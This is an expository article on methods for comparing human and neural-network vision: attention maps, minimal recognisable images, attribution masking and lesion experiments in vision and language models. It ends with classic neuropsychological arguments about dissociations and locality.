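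### Centre bias and smoothing

People tend to look at and click on the middle of a picture, partly because photographers put the subject there. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) tested four networks trained on recordings of human attention and found that the networks' maps depended mainly on distance from the centre of the frame. The networks predicted real viewers' attention better than two older programs that respond to local contrast.

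Suppose a bright central blob accounts for 40% of the variation in both a person's map and a network's map. If the maps are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate at 0.4. A simple control is to compare the person's map of one picture with the network's map of another. If the correlation is still 0.4, the similarity does not depend on what is in the picture.

The researcher can also remove the part of the correlation that the average map explains:

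r′ = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between the two maps, and a and b are their correlations with the average map. If r is 0.5 and the blob again accounts for 40% of each map, r′ is 0.17. This correction can be too strict when the objects really are in the middle, so a report should give both r and r′.

Smoothing raises the similarity further. If a broad shared pattern accounts for 20% of the variation in each map and the rest varies independently from pixel to pixel, the maps correlate at 0.2. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels leaves the broad pattern unchanged but divides the variance of the rest by 16, which raises the correlation to 0.8. This helps if the fine detail was measurement noise, but it hides the detail if it was a real difference between the observers. The 0.8 also means very little if the broad pattern was the central blob.

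Smoothing also makes high correlations more likely by chance. Correlations between unrelated maps of 224 by 224 independent pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.004. Smoothing the maps with a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels raises that figure to about 0.11. The ceiling and the control with mismatched pictures therefore need the same smoothing as the comparison.

### Minimal recognisable images

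In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest part of a picture that people can recognise. They repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until they reached a *minimal recognisable image*. At least half of people recognise such an image, but fewer than half recognise any of five slightly reduced versions of it. More than 15,000 people took part. In one pair that Ullman shows in *Minimal Images Class*, 93% recognised the minimal image and only 3% recognised the reduced one.

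On average, the proportion of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71 between the two versions, while the recognition rate of the computer models of the time fell by only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models lacked.

Choosing the pictures at one observer's limit could produce this difference by itself. Suppose observer A can recognise a crop as narrow as 30 pixels, while observer B needs at least 40. Shrinking the crop from 30 to 29 pixels takes A from success to failure, but B fails both times and shows no drop. If the experimenter had instead chosen crops at B's limit, only B would show a drop.

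Two later studies chose crops near the point where networks stop recognizing them. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, tested every square region of a given size in 500 photographs. They found many places where moving the region by one pixel, or shrinking it by two, changed whether the network classified it correctly. They then showed people 40 pairs of regions that differed by this two-pixel change in size. Funke and colleagues ran a search similar to the original, but with the network BagNet-33 instead of people.

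| Study | Whose limit set the crops | Drop for people | Drop for networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullman and colleagues | People's | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Networks' | 0.145 | 0.56 |
| Funke and colleagues | BagNet-33's | Not tested | 0.99 |

The last two network figures are drops in the probability the network assigned to the correct class, so they are not exactly comparable with the share of people who answered correctly. Even so, the table shows that networks have sharp limits too.

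The limits do seem to fall in different places. For six of the original pictures, Srivastava and colleagues found that the minimal regions of people and networks overlapped by less than 6%. People's regions were centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head, while the networks' often contained mostly background. The researchers also found 5.3 minimal images per picture for people and 13.4 for networks, but this is weaker evidence because a more thorough search finds more minimal images. The search for networks covered every position, while the search for people followed only the crops that descended from a recognisable one.

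### Click maps and alignment training

In ClickMe, a game that Drew Linsley and colleagues presented in 2019, a player marks the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object. The network VGG16 then classifies the object from those parts alone. In an earlier game, Clicktionary, another person guessed the object instead. Fel and colleagues had maps of the marked parts for 196,499 pictures from ClickMe and 200 from Clicktionary.

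These maps record what players think will help a partner, which may not be what the players use themselves. ClickMe players could also learn what helps VGG16. Fel and colleagues consider the smaller Clicktionary set more reliable.

They compared the ClickMe maps with gradient maps from 84 networks. Each network's score was its correlation with the ClickMe maps divided by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two random halves of the players. The best network, DenseNet121, scored 38%. ConvNext, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored only 22%, the same as a version of BagNet with 63% accuracy. Only 42 networks scored higher than the average ClickMe map, which is the same for every picture and mostly reflects centre bias.

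The percentages are somewhat too high because each network was compared with a map from all the players, which is less noisy than a map from half of them. The ceiling for that comparison is about 0.89, and using it reduces DenseNet121's score from 38% to about 28%. All the scores fall in proportion, so the ranking stays the same.

Among the networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found the same pattern in hundreds of networks, 111 of which matched human accuracy and four of which exceeded it. The most accurate networks were also worse than some older ones at predicting the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the part of a monkey's visual system that handles objects. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, predicted these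 responses no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

The neural result makes it less likely that the decline comes only from the way people click. The gradient maps could still account for part of it. Raw gradients are grainy, and a network with grainier maps gets a lower correlation than one with smoother maps, even if both rely on the same regions. In the 2025 comparison, the highest-scoring network was a ResNet trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, and such training is known to make gradients less grainy. A stronger test would use occlusion or random masks on the same networks.

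Fel and colleagues also trained networks to have more human-like maps, penalising each network for wrong labels and for the difference between its gradient map and the ClickMe map. To measure that difference, they put both maps on the same scale, set below-average values to zero and compared the maps at several resolutions. The alignment of a vision transformer rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%.

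Some evidence suggests that training a network to produce human-like gradients also changes how it decides, although a network might learn such gradients without deciding much differently. In a separate experiment, the retrained transformer's accuracy varied with how much of the object was visible, and did so in a more human-like way than before, although the training had not aimed at this. Linsley and colleagues report that networks trained this way also predict neurons' responses better.

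### Turning a network's map into a test for people

In MAPS (Masked Attribution-based Probing of Strategies), Muzellec and colleagues made attribution maps from a network, hid all but the highest-ranked pixels in each picture, and asked people to recognise what remained. If people rely on the same pixels as the network, they should find the same pictures easy or hard whether the pictures are masked or intact.

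In each trial, a picture of one of ten kinds of object appeared for 100 milliseconds, then a blank screen for another 100. The participant then chose between two pictures, one of which showed the same kind of object. *Consistency* is the correlation, across pictures, between people's accuracy on the masked versions and their accuracy on the intact ones.

Muzellec and colleagues ran a Bubbles experiment on 40 pictures to get a benchmark. They made 50 versions of each picture, with 20 random apertures per version, and collected 18 answers to each version, for about 36,000 trials. They combined the masks into one map per picture, giving more weight to masks that led to higher accuracy. In about 10,000 further trials, people saw only the 5% to 50% of each picture that ranked highest on its map. Another group saw the object cut out from its background.

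The cut-out objects gave an accuracy of 0.93 but a consistency of only 0.38, while the best parts from Bubbles gave 0.83 and 0.56. The paper lists "pixel budgets" of 90.88% and 80% for these results. These must be the shares of the picture that were hidden, because the Bubbles pictures never showed more than 50% and the paper describes the cut-out objects as having very few pixels. People therefore saw about 9% of each picture with the cut-out objects and 20% with the Bubbles parts.

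Muzellec and colleagues call the cut-out object a bad explanation of how people recognise the pictures because its consistency is low. But some intact pictures may be hard because the object blends into its surroundings. Cutting the object out removes this difficulty, so consistency could be low even if people rely only on the object. With 40 pictures, a correlation of about 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.12, so the gap between 0.38 and 0.56 could also change with a different set of pictures.

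### Choosing a network and an attribution method

Muzellec and colleagues tested 11 networks and 12 attribution methods. Maps from different methods applied to the same network differed more than maps from the same method applied to separately trained versions of the network. Comparing people with a network using only one attribution method could therefore mislead. However, they describe training only the last layer and freezing the rest. If the separate versions shared the frozen layers, they were much more alike than networks trained from scratch, and this test understates the variation between training runs.

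With so many methods available, a researcher can easily pick the one whose results look most human. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) asked people to mark the parts of pictures that influenced their judgement of whether AI had made them, then looked for the attribution method that produced the most similar maps for AI-image detectors. This suited the study's aim of finding explanations that people consider plausible. But because the method was chosen for its similarity to the marks, that similarity isn't evidence that the detectors and the people use the same parts.

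MAPS chooses by behaviour instead. For pairs of networks, Muzellec and colleagues measured how similar the two networks' maps were under each method. They then showed both networks pictures masked with one network's map and correlated their accuracies. When one of the pair was ResNet-50, methods that gave more similar maps also tended to give more strongly correlated accuracies (r = 0.70). This figure is biased upward because it is the best result from 12 cut-offs for the share of visible pixels. With 12 methods, the best of 12 independent chance correlations would average about 0.5. The true chance average is lower because neighbouring cut-offs are not independent.

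The best method, Noise Tunnel Saliency, averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture. Its masks gave an average correlation of 0.73 between networks, compared with 0.66 for the worst method, Deconvolution.

### Results for people, macaques and neurons

The human test used maps from ConvNeXt, the network whose accuracies on intact pictures best matched people's. Fifty-six people saw the masked versions of the same 40 pictures. With only 5% of the pixels visible, they were right 84% of the time. Their accuracy was higher than with the Bubbles pictures (p = 0.016). The paper also reports better consistency, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

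| What people saw | Share visible | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object cut out | About 9% | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Best parts from Bubbles | 20% | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| ConvNeXt's top pixels | 10% | At least 0.84 | 0.40 |

When people could see about a tenth of the picture, the network's pixels were hardly more consistent with intact vision than the cut-out objects the paper uses as its example of a bad explanation.

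Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the network could replace people. ConvNeXt's accuracies on its own masked pictures matched people's accuracies on the intact ones about as well as the Bubbles results did (p = 0.684 for the difference). They conclude that MAPS can replace tens of thousands of Bubbles trials with about 4,000 on intact pictures. But failing to find a difference does not establish that the two methods are equally good, especially when the test compares only six cut-offs. All six use the same pictures and the same network, so the test can't show whether the result holds for other pictures or networks.

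The paper reports that Noise Tunnel Saliency did significantly better than Deconvolution in this comparison, with t(5) = 1.888 and p = 0.009. These numbers are inconsistent, because a t of 1.888 with five degrees of freedom gives a one-sided p of about 0.06.

Two macaques did the same task with intact pictures. A ResNet-50 trained without labels matched them best. Its accuracies correlated more strongly with the monkeys' when its pictures were masked with the better method than with the worse one (p = 0.019). With the better method, the correlation was close to the 0.79 between monkeys and people. Muzellec and colleagues also recorded from the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex. The network's internal activity predicted the neurons' responses better when its input was masked with the better method (p = 0.017).

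In both experiments, only the network received masked pictures. The results show that the better masks preserve more of the information the network needs to resemble a monkey, but not that the monkeys or their neurons rely on the pixels those masks keep. Testing that would require showing the masked pictures to the monkeys too.

### Whether MAPS escapes the objections to Bubbles

Random apertures often show one useful feature without another that normally goes with it. MAPS avoids this problem because its masks show all the highest-ranked pixels together. Consistency is also a better check than accuracy, which Gosselin and Schyns used for Bubbles, because people can be equally accurate on two sets of pictures but find different ones difficult.

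Murray and Gold's main objection still applies. With between 50% and 95% of the picture grey, people may use whatever is left instead of what they would normally use. Showing only the unmasked pixels tests whether they are enough, not whether people need them, although Muzellec and colleagues describe the masks as testing both. Testing whether people need those pixels would require hiding them and showing everything else.

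The shape of a mask can also reveal the answer. Every pixel is either fully visible or grey, so if the visible pixels follow the outline of an elephant, people might recognise the elephant from the outline alone. One control is to fill the same holes with pixels from an unrelated picture and see if people still answer "elephant". Another is to show an equally large area in the centre of the picture, which would show how much of the result comes from centre bias. For the network, repeating the test with a colour other than grey would help to rule out missingness bias.

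Fel and colleagues found that ConvNeXt's maps had little in common with people's clicks, while MAPS found that people recognise objects from the pixels that ConvNeXt ranks highest. The studies used different attribution methods and tasks, but the results would be compatible even without those differences, because a person who normally looks at a dog's face can still recognise the dog from its legs and tail.

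### Equal accuracy and equal maps

High accuracy can come from very different computations. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline among several short, open lines. The network was right 99.95% of the time, and people were right 88% of the time. But the network's accuracy fell close to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, a change that would hardly affect a person. This suggests that the network had not learned to follow a line all the way round.

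A BagNet, which combines evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels and cannot follow a long line, still reached almost 90% accuracy. Its patch scores showed that it relied on short lines with a free end. These usually meant that the main outline was open, because the extra lines were all longer than a patch. When Funke and colleagues added shorter extra lines, the BagNet failed but the ResNet did not, so the ResNet must have used something else. An explanation of one network does not automatically apply to another with similar accuracy.

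Comparing errors picture by picture is stricter than comparing accuracy. Wichmann and Geirhos recommend a measure called *error consistency*, which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are each right on 80% of pictures and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68%. If they agree on 84%, their error consistency is 0.5. Across the 11 networks in MAPS, more accurate networks also matched people's picture-by-picture accuracy more closely (r = 0.90). This is compatible with the finding that maps diverge as accuracy rises, because observers can fail on the same dark or cluttered pictures while relying on different parts of the pictures they get right.

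Matching maps also leave it uncertain whether a person and a network use the same features in the same way. For example, a person might recognise a face only when the eyes are above the mouth, while a network adds up evidence for eyes and a mouth wherever they are. Bubbles would highlight the eyes and mouth for both. Moving the mouth above the eyes would reveal the difference, because the network would still recognise the face and the person would not.

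Fel and colleagues tested how observers use regions as well as which ones they use. They showed 199 people and the networks between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels from Clicktionary, and measured how quickly accuracy rose as more became visible. An ordinary vision transformer needed more of the object than people did to reach the same relative accuracy. Among networks not trained on click maps, a BagNet had the curve most like people's. BagNets cannot take account of how distant parts are arranged, so even a matching curve does not prove that a network processes the image the way people do.

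Daube and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior in understandable functional features*, studied facial features rather than image locations. They generated realistic three-dimensional faces with random variations in shape and texture, and people rated how much each face resembled each of four people they knew. They then predicted the ratings from the internal activity of five networks trained for different purposes, and used reverse correlation to find the facial features behind the ratings and behind each network's predictions. The networks that predicted people's ratings better did so because they shared more of these features with people. Because this method varies the features themselves, it doesn't need holes or grey patches, but it works only for objects that the experimenter can generate and control this precisely.

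## Removing units from a network

In a lesion experiment on a network, the experimenter leaves the inputs unchanged and works through four steps:

1. Choose a part of the network, or a group of parts.
2. Run the network on test inputs, replacing the output of each chosen part with zero, its average or its value for another input.
3. Compare performance with that of the intact network, for each class or task as well as overall.
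4. Do the same with control groups of equal size and similar activity.

The smallest part of a fully connected layer is a single unit. In a convolutional layer, experimenters usually remove a whole *channel*, which is the output of one filter at every position in the picture. Most language models are transformers. They contain *attention heads*, which move information from one word to another, and blocks of units that process each word separately. An experimenter can remove a head, a whole block or individual units within a block. Papers on language models usually call these units neurons.

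Replacing the part's output directly is safest. Setting a channel's weights to zero has the same effect only if no later step adds a constant. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales and shifts each channel, can turn a zero into a value far from zero.

### What to put in place of the output

Suppose unit A outputs either 4.5 or 5.5, with an average of 5, and its value has nothing to do with the answer. Unit B outputs 3 for pictures of class X and 1 for pictures of class Y. A unit in the next layer computes

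h = max(0, A + B − 5)

and the network answers X if h is above 2.

| Output of unit A | h for class X | h for class Y | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (4.5 or 5.5) | 2.5 or 3.5 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Its mean (5) | 3 | 1 | 100% |

Setting A to its mean changes h by only 0.5. Setting it to zero turns off the next unit, which also blocks the information from B. As with the vernier observer's left unit, this damage does not show that A carries information about the answer. In a transformer, every head and block adds its output to a running total that later parts take as input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing an irrelevant part can therefore push later parts outside their normal range.

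Setting a unit to its mean output can do significantly more damage than setting it to zero, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found for channels in networks trained on CIFAR-10 (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*). This is likely because these channels cannot output negative values and may output 0 much of the time. If a unit outputs 0 for 90% of pictures and 10 for the rest, its mean is 1. Zeroing the unit changes its output for only 10% of pictures, while using the mean changes it for all of them. It therefore helps to plot a unit's outputs before choosing a replacement.

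Replacing a unit's activation deletes information about the input, but it can also insert misleading information, as Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. To reduce the second effect, they search for the constant replacement that gives the lowest average loss. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

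One experiment compared ways of replacing the output of a head or block in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In each test sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. For the median head or block, the constant that kept loss lowest caused only 11% as much loss as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as a value from a random other sentence. Most of the loss from zeroing a typical part therefore arose because the zero gave the rest of the model a misleading input.

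### Selecting a group and testing it on new data

To remove the units that respond to faces, an experimenter first has to find them. Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's *class selectivity* by comparing its average output for one class with its average for all the others:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average output for the class that activates it most. A unit that averages 6 for bedrooms and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the unit has the same average for every class, and 1 means that only one class activates it. A unit that averages 0.06 and 0.02 also scores 0.5, so the index doesn't measure how active the unit is. The experimenter ranks the units by the index and removes, for example, the top 1%. Alternatively, the experimenter can remove each unit in turn and rank the units by the damage this causes.

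Both rankings depend partly on chance. Suppose removing a unit has no effect on average accuracy for a class, but switches 5% of the answers between right and wrong, equally often in each direction. With 200 pictures, the measured change in accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Of 256 such units, the one that looks most damaging will appear to lower accuracy by about 4.5 points, but its effect on new pictures will average zero. Similarly, if one such unit is removed and accuracy is measured on 365 classes, the worst-affected class will show a drop of almost 5 points by chance.

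The remedy is to choose the units and the class of interest with one set of data and measure the damage with another. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used 1,000 examples of each task to choose parts of language models and 200 others to test the lesions.

### Control lesions

Removing any large group of units may hurt a network, so the experimenter also needs to remove random groups of the same size. The random units should come from the same layers and have similar average activity and variability, because removing nearly inactive units usually changes little. Li and Subramani matched the number and type of parts. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compared selected units with random ones and with the least active ones, which are a weak control.

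The number of random groups matters too. Even if the selected group is no different from the others, one time in four, removing it will do more damage than removing any of three random groups. With 19 random groups, that happens one time in 20.

Removing random groups of units as a control tests only whether the selected units matter more than others. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the key neurons for adjectives from a Llama 3 language model changed 59.2% of the adjectives' part-of-speech labels, while removing random neurons changed 4.1%. This comparison alone would not show that the neurons are specific to adjectives, because they might matter for every word. To test that, the experimenter has to measure how the same lesion affects other tasks and compare the results with the effects of lesions chosen for those tasks.

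### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues studied a small network for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They removed units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images after each step. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels generally lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels.

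Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 data, the five that did best on new pictures withstood the removal of more units than the five that did worst. In another 192 networks trained on this data with varied settings, those that were more accurate on new pictures also tended to withstand more removals (a correlation of 0.91).

Morcos and colleagues then asked whether removing more selective units did more damage. For MNIST, a unit's selectivity hardly correlated with the increase in loss after its removal (0.095). For CIFAR-10 the correlation was negative (−0.43), mostly because of the early layers. For ImageNet, removing selective channels was no more damaging than removing others. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance. But removing a harmful unit would improve the network, so a small effect of removal is not evidence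 of harm.

They had also measured only the overall loss. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on each class separately. The main network, an AlexNet, sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its channels responded to beds. Removing that channel lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Together, those two drops lower the average over 365 classes by only about 0.1 points.

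For more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points, although no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. The largest drop was 50 points, for the waterfall class after a waterfall channel was removed. With 200 test pictures per class, a drop of 10 points is larger than the chance maximum of almost 5 in the earlier example. Zhou and colleagues also tested networks on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and only 50 pictures of each. On the same assumptions, accuracy for the worst class there would fall by about 10 points through chance alone.

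A channel's selectivity predicted the largest drop in accuracy that removing it caused for any one class, while the relation between selectivity and overall accuracy was similar to what Morcos and colleagues had found. The class that lost the most accuracy was also fairly predictable. Given the visual concepts each channel responded to, a simple classifier identified that class correctly for 39% of the channels in two networks it had not been trained on.

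To test whether individual units were special, Zhou and colleagues removed random combinations of units. They rotated the layer's outputs into random directions, set one direction to zero and rotated the result back. This damage was less concentrated in particular classes than the damage from removing a single unit.

They also removed channels one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing five channels lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels had a negligible effect. They appear to have chosen the channels and measured the damage on the same pictures, so some of the 28-point drop may be due to selection, which did not affect the random groups.

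### Information spread over many units

Training can change how much a network depends on each unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with *dropout*, which switches off random channels during training. Removing any one channel then reduced accuracy on individual classes much less than it would have without dropout, because information about each class was spread over more channels.

*Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021) compared single units with groups of units in a face-recognition network. A random 3% of the network's output units was enough to identify faces accurately, and every unit contained useful information about identity. Removing one unit from such a network therefore leaves plenty of information about identity in the others.

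A small calculation shows how misleading single removals can be. Suppose 100 units each give weak, independent evidence about which of two faces is present. For each unit, the average outputs for the two faces differ by 0.3 standard deviations. The network adds up the outputs and chooses the more likely face. We remove units by setting them to their mean:

| Units removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% |
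| 1 | 93.2% |
| 50 | 86% |
| 90 | 68% |
| 100 | 50% |

Testing the units one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. The 100 separate drops add up to only about 10 percentage points, whereas removing all the units together causes a drop of 43. A researcher who finds no effect from single removals should therefore remove progressively larger groups, as Morcos and colleagues did. Recording graded scores as well as labels also helps.

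### Separate filters for faces and objects

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network that learns both faces and objects develops separate parts for them. They first trained one VGG16 network to identify faces and another to categorise objects. The object network did poorly on faces. They then trained a single network on both tasks, without any instruction to keep the two apart.

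Researchers ranked a network's filters for face recognition and for object recognition by the loss that removing them caused. They then removed the top 20% for faces, or the top 20% for objects, from the last convolutional layer. Each removal mainly impaired the corresponding task. The separation increased after the first few layers, and the segregation index peaked at 0.75, according to Medical Xpress' *The spontaneous emergence of brain-like functional specialization in neural networks* (2022).

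The ranking was based on damage to one task, so damage to that task is expected. The small effect on the other task is more informative. It suggests that both tasks need the early layers, while the later layers contain largely separate filters for each task.

### Language units and reasoning units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave 18 language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and ranked the outputs of each transformer block by how much more strongly they responded to sentences than to made-up words. In ten of the models, they removed between 0.125% and 1% of these outputs and tested grammar and language understanding with separate benchmarks.

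Removing the selected 0.125% of units clearly lowered performance. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, that is about 160 of 131,072 units. The average effect across models was 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random groups of the same size. With 1% removed, the models could no longer finish the phrase "The quick brown fox", and one of them repeated "fool" instead. The random groups were not matched to the selected units by layer or activity, so the gap could partly reflect how strongly active the selected units were.

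The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. Units that responded more to hard arithmetic than easy arithmetic were especially important for difficult mathematics problems in only three of ten models. Units for reasoning about other people's beliefs mattered more than random ones in four of the ten. Removing the language units left the models unable to understand any question, so AlKhamissi and colleagues could not test whether reasoning survived without language.

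Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found much clearer separation with larger models, more tasks and a different way of choosing units. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated every neuron's importance as

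(output for the original − output for the alternative) × effect of a small change in that output on the answer

For each task they took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model, and tested the lesion on all the other tasks. They never tested it on the task they had used to choose the neurons. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% for tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains:

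| Neurons chosen for | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's output with its value for the alternative version of the question, rather than zero, because zero can fall outside a neuron's natural range. But the two versions of an arithmetic question have the same grammar, so a neuron that helps to parse the question should have nearly the same value for both. Swapping the values would then have little effect, even if arithmetic questions need that neuron. It is therefore important that they found similar results with zeros and means, because those replacements would also remove the neuron's contribution to parsing.

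Tasks within a domain can also resemble each other in ways that have little to do with reasoning. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks used the same question format. Han and colleagues found that similar wording did not fully explain which tasks shared neurons. GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning problems, separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

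The size of the parts removed also affects the results. Li and Subramani chose parts of five smaller language models for six tasks and set those parts to zero. With one selection method, removing the heads and blocks chosen for a task lowered its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than removing those chosen for other tasks. For individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. With a second selection method, the differences were 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 points for neurons.

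Removing the heads and blocks still did more damage than removing random controls on most tasks, so researchers using only random controls could have mistaken them for task-specific parts. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for any one example, compared with 89% for heads and blocks. A fixed list of neurons may therefore be specific to a task but account for only a small part of how the model performs it.

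### Artificial aphasias

*Aphasia* is a loss of language caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out grammatical words, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reproduced features of both by disabling selected sub-networks, called experts, in a language model. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) added a control, comparing lesions aimed at a particular type of aphasia with random lesions of the same size. The targeted lesions produced more systematic, aphasia-like errors.

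A broader comparison found less resemblance between lesioned models and patients. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set parameters to zero in five models with about a billion parameters each and scored 112,426 outputs with a clinical test for aphasia. The models produced every symptom in the test, but mostly in different proportions from patients. Aphasia-like errors are therefore weak evidence that a model organises language as the brain does.

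The match was closer for naming pictures. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) found lesions that reproduced the complete error profiles of individual stroke survivors, with one exception. The model made far fewer formal paraphasias, which are words that sound like the right one, such as "hat" for "cat", than the patients who made them most. With many lesions to choose from, some will fit a patient by chance, so predicting the same patient's errors on new pictures would be a stronger test.

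*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 7,000 attempts to reverse such lesions by removing or adding patterns of internal activity. Some attempts stopped the model from producing the intended type of aphasia, but none restored the intact model's answer. Where the intended aphasia disappeared, a classifier labelled 52 of 53 answers as scrambled text and none as healthy speech.

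## Inferring what a unit does from the damage its removal causes

A network may lose the ability to recognise faces when an experimenter removes one unit, even if that unit doesn't itself recognise faces. The unit might instead supply something that every task needs, pass on information that other units worked out, or keep later units within their normal range. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about brain research, describes a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The ones that display no proper picture all have damage to the video card. The neuropsychologist can conclude that the card is necessary for the display, but still doesn't know how the computer works.

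### Single and double dissociations

The first check is to test the damaged network on other tasks. In a *single dissociation*, a lesion impairs one task and spares another, so the damaged part can't be one that all tasks need equally. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber explained why this is not enough (Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*). Damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell shapes apart by sight but not by touch. But the temporal lobes might still serve both senses, with sight more vulnerable to damage. Teuber therefore looked for a lesion elsewhere that made it harder to tell shapes apart by touch but not by sight.

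Two patients with memory problems form a double dissociation of this kind. Surgeons had removed parts of both of HM's temporal lobes. He could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. Many psychologists then believed that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory, a theory that fitted HM's case but not KF's.

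Even two opposite patterns can come from damage to a single system. Tim Shallice gave the standard warning in 1988. Suppose both tasks depend on one system, and performance on task I holds up well until the damage is severe, while performance on task II declines steadily:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B, severe damage | 10% | 30% |

Suppose patient A does better on task I than on task II, and patient B does the reverse, but B is worse than A at both. This pattern could simply reflect how much damage each patient has. To rule this out, A has to do better than B on task I and worse than B on task II. With a network, the experimenter can also remove 5%, 10%, 20% and so on of each group of units and plot performance on both tasks against the size of the lesion.

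### When damage has remote effects

Inferring a part's function from a lesion usually also requires assuming that the undamaged parts go on working as they did before. Farah (1994) calls this the *locality assumption* in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* and criticises it because the parts of the brain interact. A healthy region can lose activity because a damaged one no longer sends it signals, which neurologists call diaschisis. The same thing happens in a network when setting one unit to zero shuts off the next unit, which then no longer passes on information from a third.

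*Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a reply to Farah, argued that many neuropsychologists had already stopped relying on the locality assumption. It also argued that one can give it up without accepting that the brain spreads each piece of information over many units.

Davies describes a weaker assumption, *subtractivity*, which is that damage can remove components and connections but cannot add new ones. Under this assumption, a patient may still use the remaining components to do a task in a new way. A network whose weights stay fixed satisfies subtractivity, but it can easily violate locality. The experimenter can measure the violation by recording the other units' outputs before and after the lesion, which is rarely possible in a patient.

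### Plaut's network

Patient CAV could read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones. Patient PW could read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. Each patient read one kind of word better than the other patient did, so Shallice's explanation based on the amount of damage does not apply. One might infer that the brain has separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

In 1995 David Plaut showed that a network without such modules could produce the same double dissociation. The network, which Bullinaria (2005) describes in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with hidden layers of 10 units in between. Extra "clean-up" units corrected patterns of meaning or sound that were slightly wrong. The network learned to read 40 words, and the concrete words activated more of the meaning units than the abstract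 ones did.

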